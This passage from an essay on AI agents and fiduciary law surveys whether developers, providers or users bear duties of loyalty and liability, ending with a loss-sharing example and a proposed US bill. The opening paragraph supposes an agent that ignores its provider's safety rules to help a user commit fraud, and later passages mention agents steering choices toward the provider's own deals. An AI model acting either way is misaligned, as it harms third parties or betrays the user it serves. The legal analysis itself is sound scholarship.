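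Complete loyalty to the user would also be dangerous, because an agent that put its user's wishes above everything would ignore its provider's safety rules and help the user commit fraud if asked. The provider has to keep some control, so the law would need to distinguish between instructions that protect other people and instructions that make the provider money.

### Who might owe the duties instead

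The law can't simply place these duties on the software. Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) presents legal scholar Adrian McCullagh's argument that AI systems are not legal persons, so they can't consent to a legal relationship, take on duties or bear responsibility.

Treating the user as the principal in the legal sense could leave the user worse off, because principals generally bear the consequences of what their agents do within their authority, including mistakes. Pei (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Agents*, reviewed 62 academic, policy and practitioner sources and found that expectations of loyalty increasingly focus on the AI agent itself, as if it were separate from its provider. Pei warns that this could make users responsible for things they can't control while placing hollow duties on the agent. Kolt (2026) uses agency law mainly to identify problems of information,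 discretion and loyalty with AI agents, and argues that the conventional solutions have limits.

Several proposals place duties on companies. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers of AI assistants can be fiduciaries, owing their users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, as a lawyer does a client. Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply a duty of loyalty to both the company that trains the model and the one that offers the agent to consumers, especially in areas such as finance and health. They don't think disclosing conflicts of interest is enough, because the user still can't see the options the agent passed over.

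Well before AI agents, scholars began debating whether digital platforms should owe their users fiduciary duties. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) summarises the main objection, by Lina Khan and David Pozen, that a company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. They feared that the fiduciary label would do little except delay stronger regulation. Andrew Tuch replied that fiduciary law often governs people who owe duties to several parties, and that the objection confuses a firm's duties with those of its managers. Cheong and colleagues add that the fiduciary model fit platforms poorly because users rarely asked them to carry out a task. When a user asks an agent to book a flight, a duty of loyalty is easier to define. The company should not let its own deals influence the choice of flight.

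It may still be hard to show which company caused a loss when one trained the model, another wrote its instructions and a third supplied the booking tool. Employers are usually liable for what employees do in the course of their work, but courts decide what that covers partly by asking whether the employee was acting for personal reasons, which makes little sense for software. Cheong and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could instead make companies liable for certain kinds of harm without proof of fault, or require the company that holds the evidence to show that it was not responsible. They also want records of which company shaped the agent's behaviour and of when a provider's rules overrode the user's instructions.

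If such rules required a provider to repay 90% of the loss in the worked example, the user would lose only 100 when the agent failed, and the break-even probability without a check would rise from 5.5% to 30%. The provider would lose the other 900, which would give it a strong reason to make failures rarer.

Users can't yet count on this. In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill that would create a register of trusted agent providers and forbid agents from benefiting the provider's side at the user's expense, but in August it was still a discussion draft. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* finds that the law has not settled whether AI agents owe fiduciary duties, and that standard consumer terms generally leave the risk of relying on an agent with the user. Unless the contract provides otherwise, someone deciding whether to delegate today should assume they will bear the full 1,000.
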